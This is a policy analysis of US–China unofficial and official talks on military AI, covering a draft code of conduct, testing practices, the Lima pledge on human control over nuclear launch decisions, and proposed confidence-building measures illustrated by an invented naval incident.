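The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue has publicly explained the code's purpose but has not listed its restrictions or said which experts objected to them. According to *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, which announced the draft, experts agreed that "considering restrictions such as those" in the code could make systems safer and escalation less likely. An expert could have accepted that wording while opposing many of the restrictions. The announcement mentions both accidental and intentional use, so the drafters were thinking about how states choose to fight as well as malfunctions. The code therefore goes beyond a confidence-building measure and some way toward arms control,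 though it has no means of checking compliance.

HD's draft was a voluntary code, a form the US government favored. In December 2021 a US official, Josh Dorosin, told the UN talks that a "non-binding code of conduct" was the best way to make progress on autonomous weapons, SpaceWar reported. The United States and India criticized a binding agreement, while campaigners and a number of countries wanted a ban. But Dorosin's support for this type of document is no evidence that the US government would have accepted the limits in HD's draft.

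### Green-Land and Blue-Land

The Americans in the Thailand series used scenarios to move the talks "from principles to practice", as the former senior US official put it. In the Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise, one country killed the other's pilot because of an algorithm's error and had to convince its rival that nobody had ordered the attack.

It could not do so, for reasons that have little to do with AI. A government that killed the pilot will say it was an accident whether or not it was. If Green-Land thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance of an accident, the announcement gives it no reason to change that figure. Logs and testimony are only a little better, because they come from the suspect, who has had time to alter them. Green-Land should change its mind only if it sees evidence that a deliberate attacker would have found hard to produce.

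Most evidence of that kind has to exist before the shooting. Blue-Land might have published how it tests such weapons, kept dated records of their known faults, and committed itself to a procedure for investigating accidents. The former official concluded that a state cannot prove an accident unless it has done immense work on safety standards and transparency while preparing the system. Even that work probably falls short of proof, because a government could keep excellent records as cover for a deliberate attack, and better records would make the cover more convincing.

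Accurate records can also embarrass the government that keeps them. In the hypothetical clash at the reef, a file showing that Blue's engineers knew the software had trouble in rain would help show that nobody ordered the shooting, but it would also show that Blue sent the boat out despite the problem. Blue's leaders might still release the file because they would rather look reckless than look like aggressors, though their lawyers might object.

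The official who considered the exercise an eye-opener had helped run the talks, and no Chinese participant has publicly confirmed that view. However, the content of the white paper is consistent with it, and the paper is detailed, whatever its faults.

### Why AI is harder to test

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so a tester who finds an error can usually trace it to a line of code. A system based on machine learning gets its behavior from data. If the data are skewed or incomplete, the behavior will be too, and the fault won't appear in any line of code. The Defense Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), its guide to testing such systems during development, warns that the performance of "black box" components is unknown in untested scenarios.

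Rare errors also take many trials to find. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than one time in a thousand. That result applies only to the version they tested, under conditions like those of the trials. Developers update AI systems often, and some systems can keep learning in service, so the system in use may differ from the one tested.

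Armed forces face two further problems that makers of medical software, for example, mostly don't. Opponents will try to deceive the system or corrupt its data, so CNAS lists resistance to deliberate attack among the things testers must check. The most useful data are also the hardest to get. Blue can film its own motor launches in the rain, but Green won't provide its launches for filming. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), a longer version of the white paper's recommendations, accepts that militaries may have to supplement real data with synthetic data. But simulating rain accurately requires knowing how rain confuses the sensor, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

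### Twenty-two practices

The white paper recommends 22 practices, most of which concern what a military does before it fields a system. Test data should come from conditions as close as possible to real use. Testing plans should say when simulation may replace live trials and how to check that the simulation is accurate. Testers should examine the whole system as well as its parts, since components that work separately may fail together. "Red teams" should attack the system's logic to find errors its designers did not anticipate. High-risk weapons need a way to stop safely or return to an earlier state. The tests should also let lawyers judge whether a force could use the system lawfully.

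Several practices concern the people who operate and deploy the system. Testers should check whether operators can supervise it under operational conditions, not just whether the design includes controls for doing so. The results should reach the commanders and civilian leaders responsible for deploying it.

Testing should continue after deployment. A military should test a system again before moving it to a different environment, and identify and fix the hazards there. It should decide in advance who may update the software, including what changes a unit in the field may make. It should also keep checking whether the system meets its goals, and take particular care with any system that keeps learning while in use.

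Blue failed to follow several of these practices. It trained its software on clear weather and sent the boat into a storm, and it apparently had no safe mode for a lost radio link. But the practices set no minimum length for trials and no pass mark, and they give nobody the power to keep a system out of service, so the admirals who cut the sea trials short could plausibly have said they were following the white paper.

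They might also have struggled to follow all of it, because the white paper describes good practice that its authors' own governments are still working out. The Defense Department's guidebook describes its models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems as not yet comprehensive or mature, so the US military cannot yet measure very well whether an operator is really supervising. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a CNAS study of the department's testing, also treats establishing rigorous methods as work still to be done.

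### A 75 percent safety level

The talks became contentious when they turned to acceptable error rates. According to the former official, a Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was really acceptable, and the Chinese side replied that it might mean "one dead American". The former official thought this may have been a joke. This American recollection is the only public account of the exchange, so it would be unwise to infer Chinese policy from it.

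The figure is alarming if the Americans interpreted it correctly. A weapon with a 25 percent chance of an accident on each mission has a 94 percent chance of at least one accident in ten missions. But a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of, and even a much better figure can be misleading.

Suppose that one in every thousand small craft approaching Blue's patrol boat is an attacker, and that the software classifies 99 percent of attackers and 99 percent of harmless craft correctly. Out of 100,000 craft, it will flag 99 of the 100 attackers and 999 harmless craft. About ten out of every eleven craft it would fire on are therefore harmless, even though it is 99 percent accurate. Blue can reduce that number by raising the software's threshold for firing, but then it will miss more attackers. Engineers can't settle how much risk to its sailors Blue should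 accept to protect people on harmless craft.

The white paper sets no common figure. It calls for clear performance measures and, in systems that include generative AI, for errors in weapon control and critical decision support to stay within "negligible limits", which each military must define and test for itself. This was probably the only wording the experts could agree on. Both the participant who wanted 75 percent and the Americans who were appalled could sign it, but a military that had to write down its own figure would at least have to defend it to its own commanders.

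### Investigating an accident without the other side

After a serious accident, the country harmed will want to know what happened, but the country responsible will not let it investigate. The former official gave the example of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. China would not let the board examine a Chinese military accident, and the United States would be unlikely to welcome Chinese investigators.

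Under the proposal, each country would investigate its own accidents by standards both had agreed on beforehand. An accident that killed someone or destroyed a major asset, such as a tank or ship, might trigger an investigation. The other country would need to trust that the investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until the problem was fixed. The official thought this was the part of the testing guidelines that "could be practical" and make weapons safer.

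In the white paper this became a recommendation that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", in exercises as well as operations. The longer text lists what such standards might cover:

- which incidents call for an investigation, and whether it takes place inside or outside the country concerned;
- how investigators get access to classified information, and what they publish or protect;
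- how the military repairs the fault and limits the damage;
- how much it tells others about the incident, the investigation and the repair.

The text settles none of these points. It does not even rule out an investigation beyond national borders, though the former official plainly expected governments to refuse one.

According to CISS, participants in the China–Europe series noticed the same gap when they worked through the case of misidentified civilian vessels. They found that agencies and countries had no standard protocol for communicating after an incident. In a second case, set in a land war, they stressed the need to establish whether the fault lay with the algorithm, the operators or the people overseeing the decision. An investigation standard needs to address that question. If Blue's inquiry reports only that "the software misclassified a launch", it will omit the admirals' decision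 to shorten the trials.

Green could check part of the result of such an inquiry for itself. Satellites would show whether Blue's patrol boats stayed in port, but not whether the new software was any better. Blue could also give a neutral party a digital fingerprint of its software and test records before anything goes wrong. This is not among the 22 practices, but it would be consistent with them. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents and no longer matches if anyone changes them, so Green would know that Blue had not rewritten the records after the shooting, but not whether Blue had falsified them from the start.

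Both countries would also need somewhere to present the findings. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum for AI incidents that would draw on the two militaries' existing talks on maritime safety. They argue that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. An inquiry is more likely to get a fair hearing if it reports to people who already meet every year than if it arrives in the middle of a crisis.

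### What each side would have to reveal

The white paper asks states to publish some information about how they test, and much less about what the tests find. The longer text suggests releasing, where national security allows, policy and doctrine for designing AI-enabled systems, standards for documenting them, criteria for test rigor and accident severity, and legal review procedures. It does not ask for test scores, training data or software, which Blue had good reason to keep from Green.

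This limit is sensible, but it restricts what a rival can learn. Green could read Blue's rule that critical components need the most rigorous tests without knowing whether Blue had followed it.

China would also give up more than the United States by sharing this information. The United States already publishes a good deal of it, including the 2025 guidebook. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said that the United States knew very little about how robust the Chinese military's testing was or what procedures it had to prevent AI accidents. An American negotiator could therefore offer mostly what Beijing can already download, while asking for information that the PLA has chosen to keep to itself. A Chinese officer may see this more as a request for intelligence than as mutual transparency, and with some justification, since the weaker military usually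 has more to lose when its shortcomings become known.

The wording of the 22 practices suggests that the experts felt this difficulty. They mostly say what militaries must or should do about data and test design. But on matters between governments, they often say only that governments should "consider" a role for the UN, standards for investigations, or which practices might one day go into a binding agreement and how anyone would enforce it.

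### The response from governments

Pentagon officials met the US team before the Thailand talks, but what they thought of its plans is not public. The meeting shows that the Pentagon knew about the standards and was willing to listen, but not that it endorsed them. The former official could only hope that the Chinese participants were briefing their own officials too.

Neither government has announced adopting the code or the white paper. The Defense Department's guidebook, published nine months after the white paper, covers some of the same topics, such as repeated testing throughout a system's life. But American testers had been working on these problems for years, and several participants in the talks had a background in that work, so the ideas may have come from the Pentagon in the first place.

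The two governments' record on broader official texts is not encouraging. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" adopted at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the declaration at a later summit, although the Chinese delegation said there that weapons should always remain under human control. The United States stayed away from an informal UN exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN members discuss AI military domain* (2026). Governments that will not join a general statement with dozens of others might still accept a narrow technical arrangement with each other, but there is no public sign that they have discussed one on testing.

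States seem least likely to adopt the final practice, which is to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience and to approach military AI with "caution, pause, and review". The use of AI targeting in the war with Iran has since run counter to this approach.

Publishing test procedures is more promising, because neither government has to wait for the other. It also has support in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, where Colin Kahl listed an exchange of testing principles among possible measures. If the PLA published even a thin equivalent of the American guidebook, outsiders would have their first good reason to think that the Chinese government had listened to the Chinese experts.

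## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

In April 2024, Kahl and Hass reported for Brookings that the American and Chinese Track II teams agreed that humans, not AI-enabled systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. On November 16 of that year, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and their governments announced that the two presidents had endorsed nearly the same principle.

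### The wording in Lima

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same sentence in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Governments normally write their own accounts of a meeting, so such a close match almost certainly means that officials negotiated the sentence beforehand.

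Neither version of the sentence mentions AI. Only the rest of the paragraph it appears in connects it to AI, and on its own it would equally rule out a launch triggered by a simple electrical circuit. Both versions affirm a need, which is weaker than a promise. They don't define human control or name anyone to follow up.

According to the American text, the leaders also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout omits this and the American wording on the risks of AI systems. Both points appear in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a spokesperson issued about three and a half hours later. Beijing therefore accepted the wider language but gave it less prominence.

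### Broader words in 2026

The Chinese readout of Xi's September 2026 visit to the White House contained a much broader statement, "AI must be kept under human control". Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, shows that this sentence belongs to the readout's account of what Xi said. The account of Trump's remarks mentions only dialogue and cooperation on AI. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) likewise presents human control as something Xi said the two sides should maintain. The statement was therefore a Chinese position, and Trump may or may not have agreed with it.

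The September sentence covers every kind of AI, but the passage it comes from doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It could be read as a rule about launch orders or about chatbots. The passages on AI that Lonergan quotes from the American fact sheet announce a dialogue and an incident channel but contain no similar sentence on human control. A few hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that both he and China wanted to leave "super intelligence", his name for AI, "exactly where it is".

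The leaders apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, just back from the trip, told CNBC on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

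One of Bessent's statements calls for human involvement in every military decision, the other only in major military actions. In the invented clash at the reef, Blue's patrol boat fired while out of contact with its operator. That would break the broader rule, unless sending the boat out counts as involvement, but killing three sailors in a small boat probably falls outside the narrower one. A nuclear strike is a major military action by any standard, so on nuclear weapons the Shenzhen understanding covers at least as much as the Lima one. But a minister's television interview is a poor substitute for a written text, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Lima remains the only understanding on military AI for which both governments have published matching wording.

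### What US policy already required

The Lima sentence required nothing new of the United States. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which sets out US nuclear policy, had already committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment the same year. The Lima sentence covers the decision to begin nuclear use, but not the information behind that decision or a decision to end nuclear use.

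The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed about five weeks after Lima, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president can replace a posture review alone but needs Congress to change a statute. However, the provision only states policy and does not ban any particular system or withhold money. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023 would have denied funds for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

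Not everyone accepted the principle of human control. In 2019 two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that shrinking warning times might require an automated system, based on AI, to order a nuclear response. They called it a "dead hand", after the Soviet system built to allow retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Few American officials wanted such a system, but the US–China affirmation of human control in Lima made one harder to propose.

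### Why both leaders could agree

In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. Asked whether the danger was imminent, he said he did not believe so. He thought the longer-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach an understanding on "basically anything" in either field.

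The agreement did not require inspectors because it set no limits on anything they could count. Neither military had to remove a weapon, cancel a program or, as far as outsiders can tell, change a procedure, and no agency had to staff an office. Testing standards and rules for encounters at sea require more than this.

The leaders also had a selfish reason to agree. Keeping the launch decision away from machines protects the US president's authority over it and, in China, the Communist Party's command of the army. China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first also gives it less reason than some states to want a very fast launch, so Xi probably had little interest in letting software make the decision.

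Biden had two months left in office, and the White House wanted to show that the two countries could still manage risks together. In its readout, China referred to a smooth transition. Sullivan said the outgoing team had no assurance that Trump's would keep the agreement. An agreement that required so little was at least unlikely to attract much opposition from the new administration.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's policy center, suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear questions. Traditional nuclear diplomacy has done badly, and the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. But the success in Lima is only weak evidence for this suggestion,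 because that agreement required little of either country. A measure that restricted what either country was building would be a better test.

### How much credit belongs to Track II

Kahl told a Brookings audience in January 2025 that the teams were "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the dialogue had found agreement. That order of events is accurate, but Kahl did not say that the dialogue had led to the endorsement. Schneider recalled in the same discussion that the participants' first attempt at scenarios included AI and nuclear use. Schneider had wondered whether they were ready for that, and found that a hypothetical let them discuss it.

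The United States, however, had adopted this principle as official policy, independently of the dialogue, before the April 2024 commentary reported it as a shared understanding. Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office when it produced the 2022 posture review, and he joined the dialogue after leaving government. If the Track II talks made a difference, it must have been mostly on the Chinese side.

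The unofficial (Track II) talks may have contributed to the agreement. After several years of talks, the Chinese participants could have told their officials that the Americans were sincere and that the sentence hid nothing harmful to China. But no Chinese official has publicly described such advice, and Sullivan did not mention Track II when he explained the agreement to reporters.

The United States had also been asking for the commitment publicly. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match the pledge that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The US and Chinese governments held their official AI talks in Geneva that same month. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, says those talks "produced" the Lima agreement. That claim also rests mainly on timing,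 but official talks lead more directly to an official statement than unofficial talks do.

Beijing's position seemed to shift during 2024. A reporter noted that China had declined to join the document on military AI adopted in Seoul two months before Lima, and asked Sullivan what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese, and said only that the two sides now had this agreement and had not had it at their November 2023 summit.

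The difference in wording may explain why China accepted the Lima sentence but not the Seoul document. The Seoul document called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, much like the American posture review, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Alternatively, China may have preferred to deal with Washington directly instead of joining a text drawn up at a conference hosted by a US ally. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

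The sequence also fits poorly with Meserole's hope that two leading powers would agree on norms for AI and other countries would then adopt them, because three Western nuclear powers had adopted the norm of human control before China did. The dialogue probably helped Chinese experts become comfortable with an idea that Washington was already promoting. But the agreement might well have happened without the dialogue, and nothing in the documents shows otherwise.

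### From the first warning to the strike

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a long process. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also includes the satellites and radars used to detect an attack, the staff who interpret their signals, the planning systems that prepare options for a leader, and the networks that carry an order to the forces.

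Suppose that Blue and Green, the two countries in the clash at the reef, both have nuclear weapons. Green has dispersed its missile units because it believes Blue is lying about the patrol boat. Blue's satellites photograph the trucks, and its early-warning software compares the pictures with those from Green's past exercises. In those exercises, a practice launch followed every time missiles moved this fast, so the software classifies the movement as preparation to fire. Its data include no example of a frightened government trying to protect its missiles, because that has never happened before.

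Another program combines this report with the fighting at sea and estimates an 80 percent chance of a nuclear attack within the hour. A planning tool then prepares three options for Blue's president. Its top-ranked option is to strike the missile units before they scatter farther. All three options are attacks, because the officers who wrote the tool's requirements had asked for ways to attack.

Blue's president has seven minutes to decide and chooses the top option on the list. A human has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima text requires. But software interpreted the trucks, estimated the danger and left out the option of waiting. If the missiles could also search for moving launchers after takeoff, software would decide where the warheads fell. The Lima text does not cover any of these steps.

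A person can correct a machine's error only if they have some independent reason to doubt it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles and because ground radars had not confirmed one. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. If Petrov had reported the warning as genuine and a Soviet leader had acted on it, a human would still have made the decision, but on the basis of the system's error.

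Sun, writing alongside Xiao and Kahl in the Brookings collection on military AI, argues that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. Sun therefore thinks those responsible for human control should be able to demonstrate it as well as assert it. Sun wants strict human roles in nuclear command, but would accept either a human "in the loop", where the machine waits until a person approves, or a human "on the loop", where it acts unless a person stops it.

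For nuclear weapons, having a human on the loop is very different from having one in the loop. A launch system with a human on the loop would fire if its supervisor hesitated, fainted or lost the connection. Sun very likely didn't mean to endorse that, since nuclear command includes many lesser tasks, such as rerouting messages around a damaged relay. But the Lima text doesn't specify which arrangement counts as human control of the final decision, or when the human must make that decision. A government could claim to comply if its leader had approved a rule for automatic retaliation years earlier.

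### What the two militaries want from AI

US Strategic Command, which commands the American nuclear forces, has openly said it wants to use AI in this process. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. He also said the command was exploring all possible technologies to help modernize nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This position is consistent with the US–China statement in Lima three weeks later, and it leaves the command free to use AI for almost everything except the final order.

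In 2019 Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, strongly supported military AI but singled out nuclear command and control as the area where he would pause. By 2024 the official US position had become more open to AI in this area, perhaps because the old systems badly needed replacing.

Much less is known about China's plans. Beijing has published nothing on AI in nuclear command comparable to the American posture review. Pentagon reports have said for several years that China is building the satellites, radars and procedures to launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack, before the first enemy warhead lands. If that is right, operators would have only minutes to interpret the data, and software that could do this faster would be attractive. Chinese analysts have also written about using AI for early warning and missile guidance, but their articles are not evidence that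 the army has bought such systems.

Outsiders can't easily infer China's motives from its forces either. Perry World House connects a Chinese missile test over the Pacific in July 2026, the third such test since the 1980s, with continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its arsenal. American planners who don't know what the missiles are for are unlikely to be confident about the software that supports them.

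### Why few expect a complete ban

Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic, according to aisafetychina, and proposes that the two countries agree on "red lines" instead. US Strategic Command's plans also suggest that a total ban is unrealistic, and there are good technical reasons to think so.

Computers have processed early-warning data since the Cold War, so a ban on AI would need to distinguish forbidden AI from permitted software. A program that removes noise from a radar signal may use machine learning or older statistics, and the difference may matter only to engineers. The same satellites often carry both conventional and nuclear messages. Sun notes that many missiles and bombers also serve both purposes, and that separating the two technically may be impractical or even counterproductive. A country that banned AI from nuclear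 communications would therefore have to remove it from much of its conventional force or build separate systems for nuclear and conventional use.

Nobody could check the result. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in which outsiders struggle to tell civilian AI from military AI, and military platforms that use AI from those that do not. Proving that an early-warning center contained no AI would require opening its software to foreign inspectors, and Blue would not release even a patrol boat's logs.

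A ban could also make some dangers worse. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between the two countries, and much of that time is spent detecting it, checking the warning and reaching the leader. Software that recognized a false alarm three minutes sooner would give the leader three more minutes to think. It might also detect a hacker in the network before a human would. But the armed forces might use the time saved to prepare an even faster response, which would leave the leader no better off. Whether they do depends on how they use AI in NC3, which a ban would not address.

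### A pledge not to interfere

Kahl proposes supplementing the Lima commitment to human control with a mutual promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If a country's warning screens go blank during a crisis, its leaders can't tell whether the cause is a faulty update, a spy's mistake or the start of an attack. They may decide to use their missiles while they still can. Each country therefore has an interest in the other's network working properly, even though that network controls weapons that could be used against it.

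Unlike the Lima statement, the pledge would restrict what the armed forces do. Military planners might want to keep the option of disrupting a rival's launch orders to limit the damage in a nuclear war. The pledge would also not be easy to verify, because a country might find an intruder in its network without learning whether AI had helped. Kahl, who suggests the pledge as one option to explore, warns that verifiable agreements on deploying AI may be hard to devise.

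Limiting the pledge to AI also leaves an odd loophole, since malicious code can cut a missile commander off from headquarters whether a human or a machine wrote it. The loophole should shrink as hackers come to use AI for nearly everything, and the pledge would then become, in practice, a promise to stay out of nuclear networks altogether.

Satellites shared by conventional and missile forces create a harder problem. During a conventional war, Blue might jam a Green satellite to stop it from directing ships, and so cut off Green's missile forces too. Blue would say it had aimed at the navy. A useful pledge would have to specify whether it covers such satellites. Covering them would give each side an incentive to route ordinary military traffic through protected satellites, but excluding them would leave out a likely cause of panic.

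Spying is another problem, because an intruder who only wants to read messages may need the same access as one who wants to block them. Neither government is likely to give up intelligence on the other's nuclear forces, so the pledge would probably have to ban disruption and tolerate espionage, although a victim who finds the intruder can't easily tell the two apart. The pledge would have some value in peacetime, when a government could cite it in refusing a reckless operation, but much less in a war.

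### More countries, or more detail

According to aisafetychina, Sun suggests extending the Lima consensus to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and taking the principle into the United Nations and other multilateral bodies.

Britain and France would be easy to include, but their signatures would change little because they made their own commitment in 2022. Russia's would matter more, but its relations with the West have been poor since it invaded Ukraine. Perry World House also records that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, which is a bad sign for any multilateral text. Negotiation among five governments could weaken even the short sentence that the United States and China have accepted.

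India and Pakistan may need the commitment to human control more than Britain or France do. They share a border, and in May 2025 a conflict between them quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Neither belongs to the group of five recognized nuclear powers in which the United States, China and Russia usually discuss such commitments. They would give up as little by agreeing as China did, so it may be worth asking them separately.

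Sun also proposes adding detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling risk to the Lima agreement between China and the United States. The agreement leaves out the stages before the decision to use nuclear weapons, and these frameworks would address them directly.

The two governments could, for example, agree never to treat two warnings of an attack as independent if the same AI program produced both. The United States has traditionally sought confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a rocket and radars that detect the missile. Suppose each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a single AI program interprets the data from both, one mistake could corrupt both reports, and simultaneous false alarms could come closer to once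 every three years.

A country that explains how it confirms a nuclear attack also tells its rival which sensors to fool. China, whose warning network is newer and more secret, might feel it was giving away more than the United States. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, while outsiders don't know exactly how China's Central Military Commission would reach the same decision. A framework that specified who must approve which decisions would therefore require Beijing to describe arrangements it has never published.

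Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists AI-related red lines in nuclear command among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. But Cai says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Even a sensible proposal would face that objection if it were copied from an American manual.

The smallest useful step would be to add the word "informing" to the Lima sentence, so that humans would also have to keep control of the actions that shape a leader's view of an attack. The United States accepted that wording in 2022, so China would be making most of the concession. China declined a document containing it in Seoul, though perhaps for other reasons, and an American negotiator could ask whether the wording was the obstacle.

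## Notification and rules for AI-enabled forces that meet

American and Chinese ships and aircraft often meet off China's coast, and a growing number of them are uncrewed. The most detailed unofficial proposals for making these meetings safer are in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which Melanie Sisson, Kahl, Sun and Xiao wrote as members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The paper dates from the second half of 2025. It refers to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and CISS posted Xiao's part on November 18.

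In the paper, Sisson, a scholar at Brookings, proposes a way to analyze crises, three other authors respond, and Sisson closes the exchange. Most of the specific measures for the two militaries come from Kahl's response. Neither Chinese author comments on Kahl's list, so the paper does not show that both delegations agreed to it.

### Four phases and three rankings

In Sisson's model, a crisis passes through initiation, action, effect and response. It begins when an AI-enabled system fails or a government uses one dangerously. The failure may be an error engineers can identify, an error they can't, or a signal distorted by natural conditions. The dangerous use may disrupt or destroy something, on purpose or by accident. Other countries then see the system act and suffer effects such as dead civilians or wrecked infrastructure. The harmed country may limit the damage locally, fight back or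 retaliate. If it uses AI to do so, it may start another crisis.

In the invented clash at the reef, the initiation was the software's mistake about a motor launch in the rain, and the effect was three dead sailors. Green saw everything from the first shot onward but nothing before it. A foreign government will usually have this problem, because the initiation happens inside the other side's software or headquarters. Most proposals for encounters are meant to give that government some evidence of what happened there.

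Sisson wants the two governments to agree on how to rank the possible causes of a crisis before they choose which to address. They could multiply each cause's probability by its seriousness, count the foreseeable situations in which each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, and sees no reason to trust one method more than another.

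The choice of ranking method still matters. Suppose an accident like the one at the reef has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year and kills three people, or 0.3 expected deaths a year. A false nuclear warning that led to ten million deaths would rank higher if its yearly chance were above about one in 33 million. Nobody can measure a chance that small, but few analysts would estimate it to be lower. Multiplying probability by seriousness therefore puts nuclear warning first under almost any estimates, while ranking by maturity would put patrol drones first because navies already use them.

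Sun prefers to combine counting scenarios with ranking technologies by maturity, because the first method misses scenarios nobody has imagined and the second can overlook an immature technology that suddenly becomes usable. Sun would therefore start with systems that are nearly ready and keep watching the rest. This is probably the most useful approach for encounters at sea, since two navies could begin with drones they can already see.

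### Kahl's eight measures

Kahl looks for "no-regrets" steps, meaning ones worth taking even if relations stay bad. He describes each in about a sentence and does not estimate how much it would burden a military, so the burdens described below are inferences.

| Measure | What a military would disclose | What it would forgo |
|---|---|---|
| A shared list of failure types and incidents | Which failures worry it | Nothing |
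| Shared definitions of dangerous AI-enabled actions | Where it draws the line between accident and attack | Some freedom to explain away its own acts |
| An exchange of testing principles | Procedures, but no code | Nothing |
| Notice of AI-enabled exercises in peacetime, with safety lessons afterward | Plans, and some of what went wrong | Surprise |
| Standard procedures for communicating after unintended effects | That one of its systems misbehaved | The option of silence |
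| Protection of official channels against synthetic media | How it verifies a message | Using AI to fake or alter the two sides' communications |
| Human authorization for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Little | Automatic fire, even in self-defense |
| No use of AI to interfere with nuclear command networks | Little | One way of disrupting a nuclear attack |

The measure on synthetic media deserves more attention than it has had. After the shooting at the reef, Blue's best hope was a quick call to Green's headquarters, but such a call is useless if the officer who answers suspects that software generated the voice. Kahl suggests that the two sides promise not to fake text and voice messages and also agree on ways to verify them. Verification is the more reliable of the two measures, because a country that checks every message against a code agreed in person doesn't have to rely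 on the other side's promise.

The pledge to require human authorization before firing would restrict a military's routine operations more than the other measures. It would have stopped Blue's patrol boat from firing when the storm cut its radio link, and the three sailors would have lived. But Green could also stop the boat from firing by jamming the link in clear weather, and then attack it while it couldn't defend itself. Kahl limits the pledge to peacetime and routine encounters, where that danger is smaller, but a navy would still want to know who decides when peacetime has ended.

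The pledge also needs a definition of authorization. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. If a captain authorizes every shot by switching a gun to automatic, the pledge permits these guns. By the same reasoning, it would also permit a drone whose operator switched it to automatic before launch.

### The Chinese responses

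Sun accepts much of Sisson's framework and goes further than Kahl in one respect. Kahl asks for notice of exercises, while Sun mentions advance notice of deployments and reports after operations as ways to restrain an arms race. Deployments are much more sensitive than exercises, so the PLA is unlikely to agree to announce them, and Sun does not claim that it would.

Sun proposes that militaries keep detailed logs of cases where a system's decision differs sharply from the expected one, such as when a drone misidentifies a target. Over time, the logs would help separate faults in the model from unexpected conditions outside it. Sun also wants crisis channels to include some technical means of telling a real malfunction from a deliberate attack, but the paper doesn't explain how that would work. A log could help if the other side believed it, but this raises the same difficulty that the Green-Land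 and Blue-Land players had.

Kahl and Sun disagree, perhaps without noticing, about how much control people should have over military AI. Kahl's pledge requires a person to approve each use of a weapon. For identifying targets in lethal operations, Sun would accept either human approval or a supervisor who can intervene. Sun would also let some surveillance and logistics systems eventually run without constant human control. A drone that fires unless an officer stops it would meet Sun's standard but break Kahl's pledge.

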